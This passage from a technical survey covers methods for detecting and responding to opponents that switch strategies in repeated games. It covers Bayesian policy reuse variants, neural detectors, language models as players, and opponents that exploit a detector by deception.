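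Storing responses in a library makes learning them more worthwhile, because the agent can use them again. If the opponent plays Tit for Two Tats for only 80 rounds, the agent loses 5 points overall by learning a response. If the opponent later returns to that strategy for another 80 rounds and the agent recognises it in 3, the agent earns about 38 extra points by using the stored response.

The response also doesn't have to be perfect. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) studied this in Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards. The agent explored for a set number of hands, estimated the two probabilities that defined the opponent's strategy, and then played the best response to its estimate. Its winnings per hand came close to the highest possible after about 200 hands against one opponent, and after several hundred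 against most others.

In matches of 100, 200 and 400 hands against opponents that never switched strategy, the agent came close to its best total by exploring for only 50 hands. Stopping somewhat earlier or later changed the total little, so a rough idea of the match length was enough to choose when to stop. This is good evidence for ending a learning phase well before the model is accurate, at least against a fixed opponent with so few parameters.

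### What to play while learning

The best policy for earning points during the learning phase is often a poor one for collecting data. The following table gives the average reward for three interim policies in the prisoner's dilemma, followed by the number of reachable state-action pairs that each policy keeps visiting:

| Interim policy | Unseen Tit-for-Tat | Unseen Pavlov | Unseen Bully |
|---|---|---|---|
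| Random moves | 2 (8 of 8) | 2 (8 of 8) | 0.5 (4 of 4) |
| Always cooperate | 3 (1 of 8) | 3 (1 of 8) | 0 (1 of 4) |
| Always defect | 1 (1 of 8) | 2.5 (2 of 8) | 1 (1 of 4) |

Random moves work well in a game this small. In a larger one, the agent may need a particular sequence of actions to reach an informative state. The bargaining game in the R-max# experiments had 13 actions, so random play would produce a particular pair of consecutive moves once in 169 attempts on average.

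Optimistic exploration with R-max is more efficient because the agent plans a route to the pairs it hasn't tried. An agent that treats a pair as known after two visits can learn all four reachable pairs against Bully in eight or nine rounds. Two visits are too few against an erratic opponent. If the opponent departs from its usual move in 10% of rounds, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two visits is misleading.

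Bayes-ToMoP, from *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, uses R-max after it classifies a strategy as new. One experiment used a grid game in which the agent had to catch its opponent at one of several goals. After 200 games, the opponent switched to a route that was not in the library. Bayes-ToMoP and BPR+ both detected the change quickly and eventually learned an optimal response. Bayes-Pepper, which can't add strategies to its library, did not recover.

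The agent could also keep playing the stored response that has earned the most against the new strategy, with occasional exploratory moves. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) presents two optimistic algorithms for a fixed but unknown MDP that, with high probability, never perform worse than an existing baseline policy while learning. An agent facing a new opponent could use its best stored response as the baseline, but it would first have to estimate how well that response does against the new strategy.

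The agent could also start its counts from a similar stored strategy instead of from zero, but it should give the old data little weight. In Hoehn and colleagues' experiments, agents won more when their initial assumptions had the weight of 2 imaginary observations rather than 20, and they did worst when those assumptions were both strong and wrong.

Some games may not need separate exploration. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* introduces OISR, a method that estimates an opponent's strategy without a library. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, the agent updated its estimate after every hand and immediately played the best response to it. Against opponents that no mixture of stored strategies could reproduce, its average regret was 0.49 times that of an agent that assumed random play. When the agent also made random moves with probability 0.1 at each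 decision, the ratio rose to 1.4, and the benefits of exploring did not make up for the losses within 4,680 hands. The changing cards and the opponents' own randomness probably gave the agent varied data anyway. An agent that settles on defection in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't get this variety.

In a competitive game, the agent may want protection against the worst case. A maximin policy maximises the reward the agent can be sure of:

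$$\max_\pi \min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma).$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximin policy is to always defect, which guarantees 1 point a round but reveals little about the opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, a maximin policy is an equilibrium strategy, and there can be several that guarantee the same amount but differ in how much they reveal. Hoehn and colleagues found that the agent learned faster in Kuhn poker when it used the equilibrium strategies that bet and called most often.

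In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), an agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and gradually moves away from it. The agent counts how often the opponent takes each action in broad types of situation. Once a frequency clearly differs from equilibrium play, the agent adds a cautious estimate of the difference to its opponent model and computes a response. Before using the response, the agent calculates the most that any opponent could win against it, and rejects the response if that amount exceeds a set limit.

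Over 800 hands of Leduc hold'em against 24 opponents, with losses limited to 0.15 chips a hand, the agent ended up earning 0.209 chips a hand more than equilibrium play. An agent that knew each opponent's strategy would have earned 1.169 more. Part of the difference comes from the limit on losses and part from waiting for evidence. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the agent needs about 1,000 observations to confirm it. Against 12 opponents whose mistakes were spread over many decisions, the agent had enough evidence to leave equilibrium play against only 1 after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. This caution suits long matches where mistakes have serious consequences, but an opponent that changes strategy every few hundred rounds could switch again before the agent had confirmed anything.

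### If the opponent switches before learning ends

BPR+ and Bayes-ToMoP rely on the usual assumption that the opponent doesn't switch strategies during the learning phase. If the opponent leaves its strategy with probability 0.01 in each round, a learning phase of 50 rounds has about a 39% chance of containing a switch, and one of 9 rounds has about a 9% chance. Efficient exploration therefore saves points and also makes it less likely that the data come from more than one strategy.

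A model fitted to two strategies can be badly misleading. Suppose the agent moves at random for 50 rounds while the opponent plays Tit-for-Tat for the first 20 and Bully for the other 30. In about 20 rounds, the opponent will defect while the agent cooperates, and after about 5 of these the opponent will cooperate in the next round. Both will cooperate in about 5 rounds, and the opponent will nearly always cooperate again afterward. The fitted model therefore describes an opponent that, after defecting against a cooperating agent, has a 25% chance of switching to cooperation for good. The best response to such an opponent is to keep cooperating until it does too, but against Bully this would earn the agent 0 points a round.

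The agent can take a while to notice the mistake because the model predicts mostly defections. Even a run of 16 defections has a 1% chance under the model. Testing the learning data for a switch before fitting the model is more effective. In the example, all 5 cooperative replies came before all 15 defections. If the opponent's behaviour had stayed the same, the chance of that order would be 1 in 15,504. The agent could then discard the data from before the switch and continue the learning phase.

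A limit on losses helps in competitive games even if the agent misses the switch. Li and Huang tested an opponent that first showed an exploitable weakness and then played the best response to whatever the agent did. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand on average, while a version without the limit lost 1.25.

### Keeping duplicates out of the library

After a false alarm, the agent may learn a strategy that its library already contains. One extra copy does little harm to its choice of policy. If Bully is stored twice, the response to both copies is to defect, and the agent's beliefs in them add up. But the library needs a performance model for every combination of policy and strategy, so doubling the number of entries quadruples the number of models. Duplicates also distort the starting belief. If the agent divides its belief equally among two copies of Bully, one of Tit-for-Tat and one of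 Pavlov, it starts with a 50% belief in Bully instead of 33%.

To prevent this, the agent can compare each newly learned model with the stored ones before adding it. The comparison has to allow for sampling error. If the opponent takes an action with probability $p$ in some state, and the two models rest on $n_1$ and $n_2$ visits to that state, the standard error of the difference between their estimates is

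$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}.$$

For $p = 0.9$ and 12 visits each, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is 0.12. An agent that treated any difference above 0.1 as a new strategy would therefore store many duplicates. Requiring a difference of two or three standard errors avoids most of them, but the agent can then merge strategies that differ. For example, it would often mistake an opponent that errs 30% of the time for one that errs 10% of the time. If the models match, the agent can add their counts to improve the estimates. It should also keep the original counts in case the merger later proves wrong.

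The agent could instead compare rewards, and store a new response only if it earns clearly more against the new strategy than every old response. This keeps the library small, but the result depends on where the simulations start. Against Pavlov, for example, always cooperating looks as good as playing Pavlov if the simulations start from mutual cooperation and never include a defection. The agent should therefore compare the responses from every state that a mistake or a probe could lead to. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* uses a library chosen in advance for its SLME method and leaves automatic library construction to future work.

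## Detection with neural networks in larger stochastic games

BPR+ learns a new response by counting what happens in each state, which is easy with the four states of the prisoner's dilemma. On a 10-by-10 grid, two predators and two prey can occupy about 94 million combinations of positions. An agent with a neural network doesn't have to visit them all, because the network estimates the value of an unfamiliar state from similar ones the agent has visited.

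But training the network takes a lot of play. Kalanther and colleagues trained each response in their pursuit game for 20 million steps, or at least 200,000 episodes of up to 100 steps. An opponent that switched every few hundred episodes would change strategy hundreds of times before the agent finished learning one response. Agents in larger games therefore usually learn their responses before play. They can learn a new one during play only if they can build on what they already know.

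Rewards are also less informative in larger games. In many of them the score does not change until the episode ends, so an agent that updates its belief from the episode's total reward, or return, gets only one observation per episode. Different opponents can also produce the same return. Suppose the agent and a partner each have five routes, and both earn 5 points if their routes fit together and 0 otherwise. From a return of 0, the agent learns only that the partner is not using the strategy that the agent's policy was made for. After a switch, the agent fails once with its old policy and then tries the other four in random order, so it fails 2.5 times on average. If the partner switches every five episodes, the agent fails in half of the episodes on average.

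### Deep BPR+ and the rectified belief

Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents*, described this weakness and proposed Deep BPR+, which also looks at how the opponent moves. The agent stores a neural-network model $\hat\sigma$ of each known strategy $\sigma$. After an episode it updates its belief as follows:

1. It fits another network, $\hat\sigma_o$, to the moves it has just observed. The training objective includes a bonus for spreading probability over several actions, which keeps the network from becoming too certain after a few moves.
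2. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(\hat\sigma_o, \hat\sigma)$ between the new network and each stored model.
3. It gives each strategy a weight that is high when this divergence is small:

$$p(\sigma) = \frac{\sum_j D(\hat\sigma_o, \hat\sigma_j)}{D(\hat\sigma_o, \hat\sigma)}.$$

4. It multiplies the weight into the usual BPR update for a return $u$ earned with policy $\pi$, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

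$$\bar\beta(\sigma) \propto p(\sigma)\,P(u \mid \sigma, \pi)\,\beta(\sigma).$$

Zheng and colleagues call the result the rectified belief. The sum in the numerator of $p(\sigma)$ is the same for every strategy, so it cancels in the last step, and each weight is effectively $1/D$.

In the example with five routes, one failed episode leaves the agent with a belief of 0.25 in each of the four remaining strategies. If the observed moves have divergences of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 1 from the stored models, the weights are 10, 2, 1 and 1, and the belief in the first strategy rises to 0.71, so the agent can pick the right response after a single failure.

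The weight does not depend on how many moves the agent has seen. With divergences of 0.1 and 0.5, it favours the first strategy by 5 to 1 after 5 moves or 500. An ordinary likelihood would favour that strategy by about $e^{20}$ to 1 after 50 moves. The weaker weight protects the agent when its networks fit badly, but it makes poor use of the evidence from a long episode. Zheng and colleagues also treat the return and the moves as independent evidence, although the opponent's moves affect the return.

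Deep BPR+ recognises a new strategy from returns alone, using BPR+'s threshold on their average likelihood. This test can fail in the games that motivated the rectified belief. Suppose the partner in the example adopts a sixth strategy that fits none of the agent's five policies. The agent tries all five in turn and always earns 0. Each stored strategy predicts a return of 0 for the four policies that don't match it, so its average likelihood stays at about 0.8, and a threshold below 0.8 never triggers learning. A test on the divergences could detect the new strategy, since the observed moves would be far from every stored model.

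### One network for many responses

Deep BPR+ stores its responses in a distilled policy network, which is one network trained to reproduce the outputs of others. All the responses share the lower layers, which process the image of the game. Each response has its own output layer, so the agent switches responses by switching output layers.

When the agent meets a new strategy, it attaches an output layer with random weights to the shared layers. It then trains the combined network with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. Once the new response is good enough, the agent distils again to include it. The agent doesn't need to keep the old training data, because the network can regenerate them for each stored response.

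The agent could instead start from its response to the most similar known opponent. Zheng and colleagues compared this with starting from the distilled network. Some stored responses worked as well, but others slowed learning badly, and the agent had no reliable way to tell them apart beforehand. In a navigation game, agents that started from an old response often kept exploring in the wrong direction. The random output layer seems to help by discarding the old behavior and keeping only what the lower layers have learned about the game.

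### The Deep BPR+ experiments

Zheng and colleagues used three small grid games that the agent saw as images. In the first, two players had to reach separate goals without colliding. In the second, they had to enter the same goal together. The third was soccer on a 5-by-5 field, where the scorer gained 10 points and the other player lost 10. The opponent had six strategies in the first game and five in each of the others. The baselines were BPR and BPR+, both rebuilt with neural networks, and an omniscient player.

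With a complete library, Deep BPR+ identified the opponent more accurately than BPR+ over ten random seeds. As expected from the example with five routes, its lead grew when the opponent switched more often, because BPR+ was still trying policies when the opponent switched again.

The test with unseen strategies used a library from which two strategies had been removed. BPR, which cannot add strategies, did poorly in all three games. BPR+ and Deep BPR+ both detected the new strategies and learned responses. Versions with the distilled network learned faster, and versions with the rectified belief earned more whether or not they had that network. Because the two parts were tested separately, these results are good evidence that each one helps. However, the opponent kept each new strategy until the agent had finished learning, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would cope with a switch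 during learning.

A later journal version, DPN-BPR+, added a fourth game and kept the same two ideas. By 2022 Deep BPR+ had become a baseline for newer methods. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Detecting Non-Stationary Opponents*, compared it with Bayes-Lab, their method for games in which the agent sees only part of the state. Bayes-Lab adds variational autoencoders, networks that compress observations into a few hidden variables, to Bayesian Policy Reuse. The agent prepares these models and its responses before play and uses them to identify the opponent during it. The table gives the average scores and standard deviations for different switch cycles, presumably the number of episodes between switches:

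| Agent | Cycle of 4 | Cycle of 8 | Cycle of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-ToMoP | −172 (108) | −16 (217) | 303 (263) |
| BPR+ | −104 (74) | 191 (112) | 563 (106) |
| Deep BPR+ | −33 (89) | 327 (89) | 729 (93) |
| Bayes-Lab | 24 (81) | 422 (83) | 793 (91) |

The four agents rank in the same order in every column, which supports using the opponent's behaviour as well as returns. But Bayes-Lab's lead over Deep BPR+ is at most about one standard deviation, and frequent switching lowers both scores by far more than the gap between them. At a cycle of 4, even Bayes-Lab scored only a small fraction of what it scored at a cycle of 12.

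### Switches within an episode

Deep BPR+ changes its policy only between episodes, whereas Bayes-Pepper can change its policy during a game. For larger problems, Chen, Liu, Huang and Fu (2022) developed a context-aware form of Bayesian Policy Reuse that tracks opponents that have several strategies.

OPS-DeMo, by Mridul and colleagues, works without episodes or rewards. It extends an earlier method, the Switching Agent Model, from opponents with deterministic actions to ones that choose at random. The agent needs to know the action probabilities of every strategy in its library. It keeps a running error $R(\sigma)$ for each one and updates it after every observed action $a$:

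$$R(\sigma) \leftarrow \min\bigl\{h,\ \max\{0,\ R(\sigma) + 1 - p(a) - d\}\bigr\}.$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that $\sigma$ gives to the action in the current state, and $h$ is the threshold. The term $d$ is a decay that cancels the errors a random strategy makes even when the model is right. With $k$ possible actions, it is

$$d = \alpha\,e_f + (1-\alpha)\,e_n, \qquad e_f = \sum_{a} p(a)\bigl(1-p(a)\bigr), \qquad e_n = \frac{k-1}{k}.$$

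The average error is $e_f$ if the opponent follows $\sigma$ and $e_n$ if it picks all actions equally often. The strictness $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how close the decay is to $e_f$. When the running error of the agent's currently assumed strategy reaches $h$, the agent declares a switch and adopts the strategy with the lowest running error. It also halves that error to avoid switching again immediately.

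Suppose the assumed strategy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so that $e_f = 0.18$ and $e_n = 0.5$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the decay is 0.212. Each likely action then lowers the running error by 0.112, and each unlikely one raises it by 0.688. On average, the error falls by 0.032 a round while the opponent plays the assumed strategy, and rises by 0.288 a round once the opponent starts choosing both actions with equal probability. At a threshold of 2, the agent detects that change in seven or eight rounds.

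Raising the strictness to 0.99 makes the error rise only 10% faster after the switch, at 0.317 a round. But before the switch, the downward drift almost disappears, so chance runs of unlikely actions reach the threshold more easily. In this example, false alarms come roughly every 90 rounds instead of every 180. Mridul and colleagues found that accuracy rose with strictness in their game, but they warned of false alarms. They don't state which threshold they used, so anyone applying the method would have to find one by simulation.

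Their game had two predators that earned 100 points by catching both prey and lost a point for each step without prey nearby. The agent controlled one predator. Its partner chased one of the two prey and changed its target every 100 steps, while an episode lasted at most 40. The baseline was a single policy trained with PPO, a standard deep learning algorithm, against the switching partner. Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes, the results were:

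| Agent | Average reward per episode | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OPS-DeMo | 90.0 | 18.8 |
| PPO alone | 60.1 | 53.0 |

The large spread in PPO's results suggests occasional failures rather than slow play. The figures are consistent with PPO failing to catch both prey in about a quarter of episodes, compared with about one in fifty for OPS-DeMo. Knowing the partner's target clearly helps. The comparison is weaker evidence for this particular detection rule, because the PPO policy saw only the current state and had no record of the partner's recent moves. A network with memory might have inferred the target without a separate detection rule.

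If the opponent adopts an unseen strategy that no stored strategy fits, the running error OPS-DeMo keeps for each stored strategy rises to the threshold. The agent then picks one stored strategy and halves its error, but that error soon reaches the threshold again and the agent picks another. A designer could use this rapid cycling as a sign of a new strategy, but Mridul and colleagues left both detecting and learning unforeseen strategies to future work.

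### Networks that adapt without a verdict

An agent can also use a trained network that maps the opponent's behaviour directly to a response. This removes the thresholds, but performance then depends on how closely the opponent resembles the ones used in training.

An early version was DRON, the deep reinforcement opponent network, which He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested on soccer and a quiz game. One network processes the state and another summarises the opponent's behaviour as a set of features $h^o$. In the mixture-of-experts version, $K$ expert networks each estimate the value of an action, and the opponent's features determine how to weight them:

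$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i(h^o)\,Q_i(s,a), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i(h^o) = 1.$$

*Double Deep Q-Learning in Opponent Modeling* (2022), which reuses this design, explains that the weights depend only on the opponent so that each expert can specialise in one type of strategy. If the weights match the true probabilities of the types, the agent picks the action with the highest expected value, much as basic BPR does with its belief.

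In soccer, an ordinary DQN trained against both offensive and defensive opponents lost much of its reward against offensive ones. DRON came close to the scores of networks trained against each type separately, and the number of experts made little difference. But the experts' weights always add up to 1, so DRON can only respond to an unfamiliar opponent with some blend of its existing experts. Zheng and colleagues add that the number of experts is fixed, that DRON usually needs hand-made features of the opponent, and that its experts are not guaranteed to respond well.

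GSCU, published in 2022, replaces the separate types with a continuous scale. According to *SOM* (2026), GSCU learns embeddings of opponent strategies before play and trains one response network for all of them. An embedding is a short list of numbers, and similar strategies have similar lists. During play, the agent estimates the opponent's embedding and responds to it. The agent may therefore have a suitable response to an unseen strategy that lies between familiar ones, without new training.

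The name stands for "greedy when sure and conservative when uncertain". Besides the response network, the agent has a fixed cautious policy, and a bandit algorithm chooses between the two based on the rewards each has earned. If the embedding misrepresents an unfamiliar opponent, the response network earns little and the agent switches to the cautious policy. This limits losses even when the agent hasn't identified the opponent's strategy correctly. But the agent doesn't learn a new response, so it may keep earning only the cautious policy's reward while the opponent plays that way.

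In-context methods give the network the record of recent play itself. The weights stay fixed, and the network adapts because the record changes. The transformer TAO collects the opponent's recent moves in a context window. The TAO paper's abstract, reproduced in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), says that TAO adapts faster to unseen opponents than competing methods and is theoretically equivalent to sampling from a Bayesian belief. If that belief covers only the training opponents, TAO, like other methods that use such beliefs, can't conclude that none of them fits.

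*CooT* (2025) applies the idea to unfamiliar partners in cooperative games, using play from earlier episodes as context. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) says that a longer context lets the network model more opponents but increases the resources needed for training. Another disadvantage is that a long context keeps old evidence after the opponent switches. If the window holds 20 episodes and the switch came 5 episodes ago, three quarters of the evidence describes the old strategy. A network can learn to discount old evidence, but probably only if the opponents it trained against also switched.

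Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, measured how well a trained opponent model transfers. Two players gathered food on a grid while fog hid distant squares. One network predicted which food the opponent was heading for and passed the prediction to the agent's policy network. They trained the agent against a forager that went for the nearest food, then tested it against two opponents its policy had never faced. In the settings where training worked well, on a map with seven pieces of food, its average lead over an agent without predictions was:

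| Opponent | Thick fog | Thin fog |
|---|---|---|
| Forager from training | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| New forager | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Player that tracks the agent to block it | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Most of the benefit carried over to the new forager, although with three training runs per setting, the agent's lead in thick fog was no larger than the spread between runs. The prediction network had also seen that forager's games before training, so the forager was wholly new only to the policy. The benefit nearly vanished against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a forager's moves reveal something the agent doesn't know, while a tracker's target is the agent itself. When they blanked out the predictions during play, the lead of 0.64 against the training opponent became a deficit of 0.47. An agent that depends on such a network may therefore do worse than one without it if the network's input stops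 making sense.

Networks that estimate the opponent's type have a similar problem when the agent acts on their output. In Kalanther and colleagues' pursuit game, a classifier trained on games between fixed policies became less accurate after about five steps, because its choices led the pursuers into positions not covered in its training. Training it on games played using its own choices removed this decline. The policy that learned to select responses by reward reached a similar score to one trained from scratch in 60% fewer training steps. So when no single stored response fits a new opponent, learning to combine the stored ones may still be quicker than learning a new response.

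### Language models as players

A language model can read the history of a game as text and choose a move without any training on that game. In principle, it could notice an opponent's switch, describe the new strategy and respond within a few rounds. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that current models do some of these steps well, but the experiments seldom test the whole sequence.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports the most direct test, a switching experiment. In its results table, the best model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover after an opponent's only switch, compared with 5.4 for ten human players. But the paper says elsewhere that the models adapted worse than people. The reported payoffs are also inconsistent. A player can earn at most 3 points in a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so one that cooperates in 81.4% of rounds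 can average at most 3.37, but the table lists 4.25 for such a player. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people or models adapt faster. Because the opponent switched only once per game, it also couldn't show whether a model recognises a strategy that returns.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) examines how well models predict an opponent's actions separately from how well they use those predictions. The models played 50-round games of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, mostly against programs that learn during play. These programs change gradually instead of switching strategies, but their exact probabilities are known, so prediction errors are easy to measure. When given the opponent's current beliefs, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7%. Asking the model to write down its own estimate of those beliefs did not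 reliably improve its predictions.

The same gap appeared in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which Xie and colleagues trained to predict the opponent's next move. Its typical error in the predicted probability was about 0.11 when it was given the opponent's type and settings, and 0.23 when it had to infer them from play. Including training examples without those details reduced the error, though not against every type of opponent. An agent facing a new strategy isn't given those details, so the condition without them is the relevant one here.

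Training on one opponent also transferred unevenly. Training Qwen2.5-7B on how to act raised its score against an opponent from that training from −13.5 to 2.3 points per match as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Against GPT-5.4, which it had not played before, the trained model scored 1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider, so the training had not given it a general way to adapt.

A model can predict its opponent correctly and still choose a bad move. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 could predict an opponent's alternating pattern but did not act on it. They tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. At each decision, the model chose an action and, in a separate request, stated its belief about the opponent's hidden cards or position. Without memory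 of earlier games, the models chose a best response to their stated belief with probability 0.39 to 0.53, compared with 0.36 to 0.38 by chance. The action should have depended on the state in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, but in 10 of these the model always chose the same action. A better detector might change little for small models like these, because their actions depend little on their stated beliefs.

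Some newer systems build an explicit opponent model around the language model. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model imitates the other negotiator based on all past episodes, and the agent tests possible offers on this imitation. The paper argues that the agent can still adapt to an opponent that changes, but the imitation represents the opponent's average behaviour over time, so it reacts slowly to a sudden switch. If the opponent switches after 100 episodes, the new strategy makes up half of the record only after another 100.

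Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, address the opposite risk, that an agent changes its approach too readily. Their agents revise their written strategies only if the history suggests a large enough gain in payoff. Like a detection threshold, this rule limits when an agent changes strategy, but it is based on the expected gain rather than on whether the opponent has changed. These agents made far fewer changes than agents that revised more freely, and ended up closer to equilibrium play in both test environments. Closeness to equilibrium doesn't show how quickly they would exploit an opponent's new strategy.

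Language models may also shorten the learning phase. In Lin, Zhu and colleagues' *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a model reads the opponent's strategy as source code, writes a program that responds to it, and improves the program using test results and game scores. This worked in several small coordination games and a cooperative foraging game. An agent normally can't read its opponent's code. But if it could describe a new strategy accurately from a few dozen moves, it might be able to write a response without the thousands of episodes a neural network needs. The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that describing the strategy would be the difficult part, although newer models may do better.

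Larger competitions don't yet separately measure the ability to detect and respond to a strategy switch. *Game Arena* (2026) had ten language models play 900,000 hands of poker. Each model could read all its previous hands and was told to play close to equilibrium, deviating only to exploit an opponent's habits. Winnings reflect adaptation along with every other poker skill. Since the opponents are also language models, nobody knows when their strategies changed, so detection delays and false alarm rates can't be calculated from the results. Measuring those would require opponents that switch at known times, sometimes to strategies chosen after the models were trained.

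## Opponents that switch in reply to the agent

The opponents discussed so far switch at fixed or random times, whatever the agent does. An opponent that watches the agent can instead choose when to switch based on what the agent does. If it also knows how the agent detects switches, it can exploit that knowledge.

### Exploiting a detector

Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma plays Tit-for-Tat until the agent settles on cooperating. The agent uses DriftER and starts relearning after three wrong predictions in a row. The opponent can then defect twice, cooperate once and repeat. The agent predicts cooperation every time and is right every third time, so it never makes three wrong predictions in a row. The opponent earns 4, 4 and 3 points per cycle, an average of 3.67 instead of the 3 from steady cooperation. The agent averages 1, which it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

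Changing the counting rule barely helps. If the agent waits for four errors in the last five rounds, the opponent can defect three times and cooperate twice in every five rounds, averaging 3.6 points. CUSUM is harder to exploit because one correct prediction doesn't cancel the earlier errors. With the settings used earlier, after an initial burst of defections, the opponent can defect in only about 27% of rounds without eventually setting off the alarm. It then averages 3.27 points and the agent averages 2.2.

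The opponent can also switch during the learning phase. In the earlier example, a switch from Tit-for-Tat to Bully during this phase taught the agent to keep cooperating. An opponent could make this switch on purpose and then keep playing Bully, earning 4 points a round while the agent earns 0. DriftER would never raise an alarm, because the faulty model predicts defection as the most likely action and the opponent always defects.

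A test that uses the model's probabilities would flag the opponent's play as suspicious after about 16 rounds. If the agent then started a new learning phase and the opponent repeated the trick, the opponent would average about 2.7 points over the cycle. That is less than it would score by cooperating, so the trick benefits the opponent only if the agent is slow to notice. The agent would still average only 0.8 points.

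### How much deception can earn

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study this problem from the side of the opponent, which they call the deceiver. The agent is a "count-based" learner, whose next move depends only on how often the opponent has chosen each action. The main example is an agent that plays whatever would have earned the most against all the opponent's past actions. The "deception bonus" is how much more the opponent earns than it would by announcing the best fixed mix of actions in advance and playing it.

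One of their games is a version of matching pennies. Both players choose heads or tails, and the agent wins a point from the opponent if the choices match and loses one if they differ. The agent can also pass, which earns it a tiny amount and the opponent nothing. If the agent starts with heads and the opponent alternates between tails and heads, the game goes like this:

| Round | Opponent's past choices | Agent | Opponent | Opponent's payoff |
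|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | heads | tails | 1 |
| 2 | 1 tails | tails | heads | 1 |
| 3 | 1 each | pass | tails | 0 |
| 4 | 2 tails, 1 heads | tails | heads | 1 |
| 5 | 2 each | pass | tails | 0 |

From then on, the opponent wins every second round, averaging half a point per round. It would earn nothing by announcing a mixed strategy, so its advantage over doing that grows in proportion to the length of the game.

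The agent loses here only because it ignores the order of the moves. If it used the last round as a state, as MDP-CL and BPR+ do in the prisoner's dilemma, it would soon predict the alternation perfectly. The result therefore doesn't directly apply to those methods, although a cleverer opponent could presumably mislead an agent that keeps separate counts for each state, as in the learning-phase example.

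Deception can require planning ahead. In another game, the opponent earns 1 point a round if it always makes the best immediate reply to the agent's next move. If the opponent instead accepts 0 in alternate rounds, the agent uses its counts to choose a move that gives the opponent a very large payoff in the other rounds. Some games offer no bonus for deception, for example when one action is best for the agent whatever the opponent does.

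Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding even a roughly optimal deceptive sequence against this learner is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. This gives the learner little protection in small games, because their exact algorithm takes time proportional to $T^k$ for $T$ rounds and $k$ opponent actions, which is easy to run for two actions and 1,000 rounds.

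The opponent doesn't need to know the agent's exact learning rule either. If it has a list of possible rules, each with a limited memory, it can prepare a deceptive sequence for each one and use a bandit algorithm to find which sequence has the highest payoff. In the long run, this guarantees at least half the best possible payoff. The proof requires a neutral action that gives both players zero payoff, so that the opponent can clear the agent's memory between attempts.

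In experiments with random payoffs, the average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games with independent payoffs. It stayed low in the independent games, probably because they often had outcomes that suited both players. An agent therefore has more reason to expect deception from a rival than from a partner, though the prisoner's dilemma example shows that a partner can also gain from it.

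### Modelling what the opponent expects

The agent can respond by working out what the opponent is likely to do next, given what the opponent expects of the agent. Yang, Hao and colleagues designed Bayes-ToMoP for this in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. The method keeps two beliefs:

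- The zero-order belief $\beta^{(0)}$ gives the probability of each opponent strategy, as in BPR+.
- The first-order belief $\beta^{(1)}$ gives the probabilities that, in the agent's view, the opponent assigns to the agent's own policies.

Each game, the agent does the following:

1. It assumes that the opponent holds the belief $\beta^{(1)}$ and chooses by expected improvement, the selection rule from Bayesian Policy Reuse. This gives a predicted strategy $\hat\sigma$.
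2. It combines the prediction with its zero-order belief, using a confidence weight $c$ between 0 and 1:

$$I(\sigma) = (1-c)\,\beta^{(0)}(\sigma) + \begin{cases} c & \text{if } \sigma = \hat\sigma,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

3. It chooses its own policy by expected improvement under $I$ and plays the game.
4. It updates $\beta^{(0)}$ from its own return and $\beta^{(1)}$ from the opponent's, both by Bayes' rule. In a zero-sum game, it can work out the opponent's return from its own.
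5. It adjusts $c$ and checks its recent win rate for signs of a new strategy.

In rock-paper-scissors, an ordinary BPR agent with a zero-order belief of 0.5 in rock, 0.3 in paper and 0.2 in scissors would play paper. Suppose the first-order belief suggests that the opponent expects paper and will therefore play scissors. With $c = 0.7$, the combined belief is 0.15 in rock, 0.09 in paper and 0.76 in scissors, so the agent plays rock. With $c = 0.1$, the belief in rock is still the highest, at 0.45, so the agent plays paper.

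The agent can't check its prediction directly because it doesn't see the opponent's strategy, so it judges the prediction by results. The obvious rule is to raise $c$ after a win and lower it otherwise. Yang and colleagues found that this made $c$ swing up and down against opponents that don't reason about the agent at all. They use the win rate $v_i$ over recent games instead:

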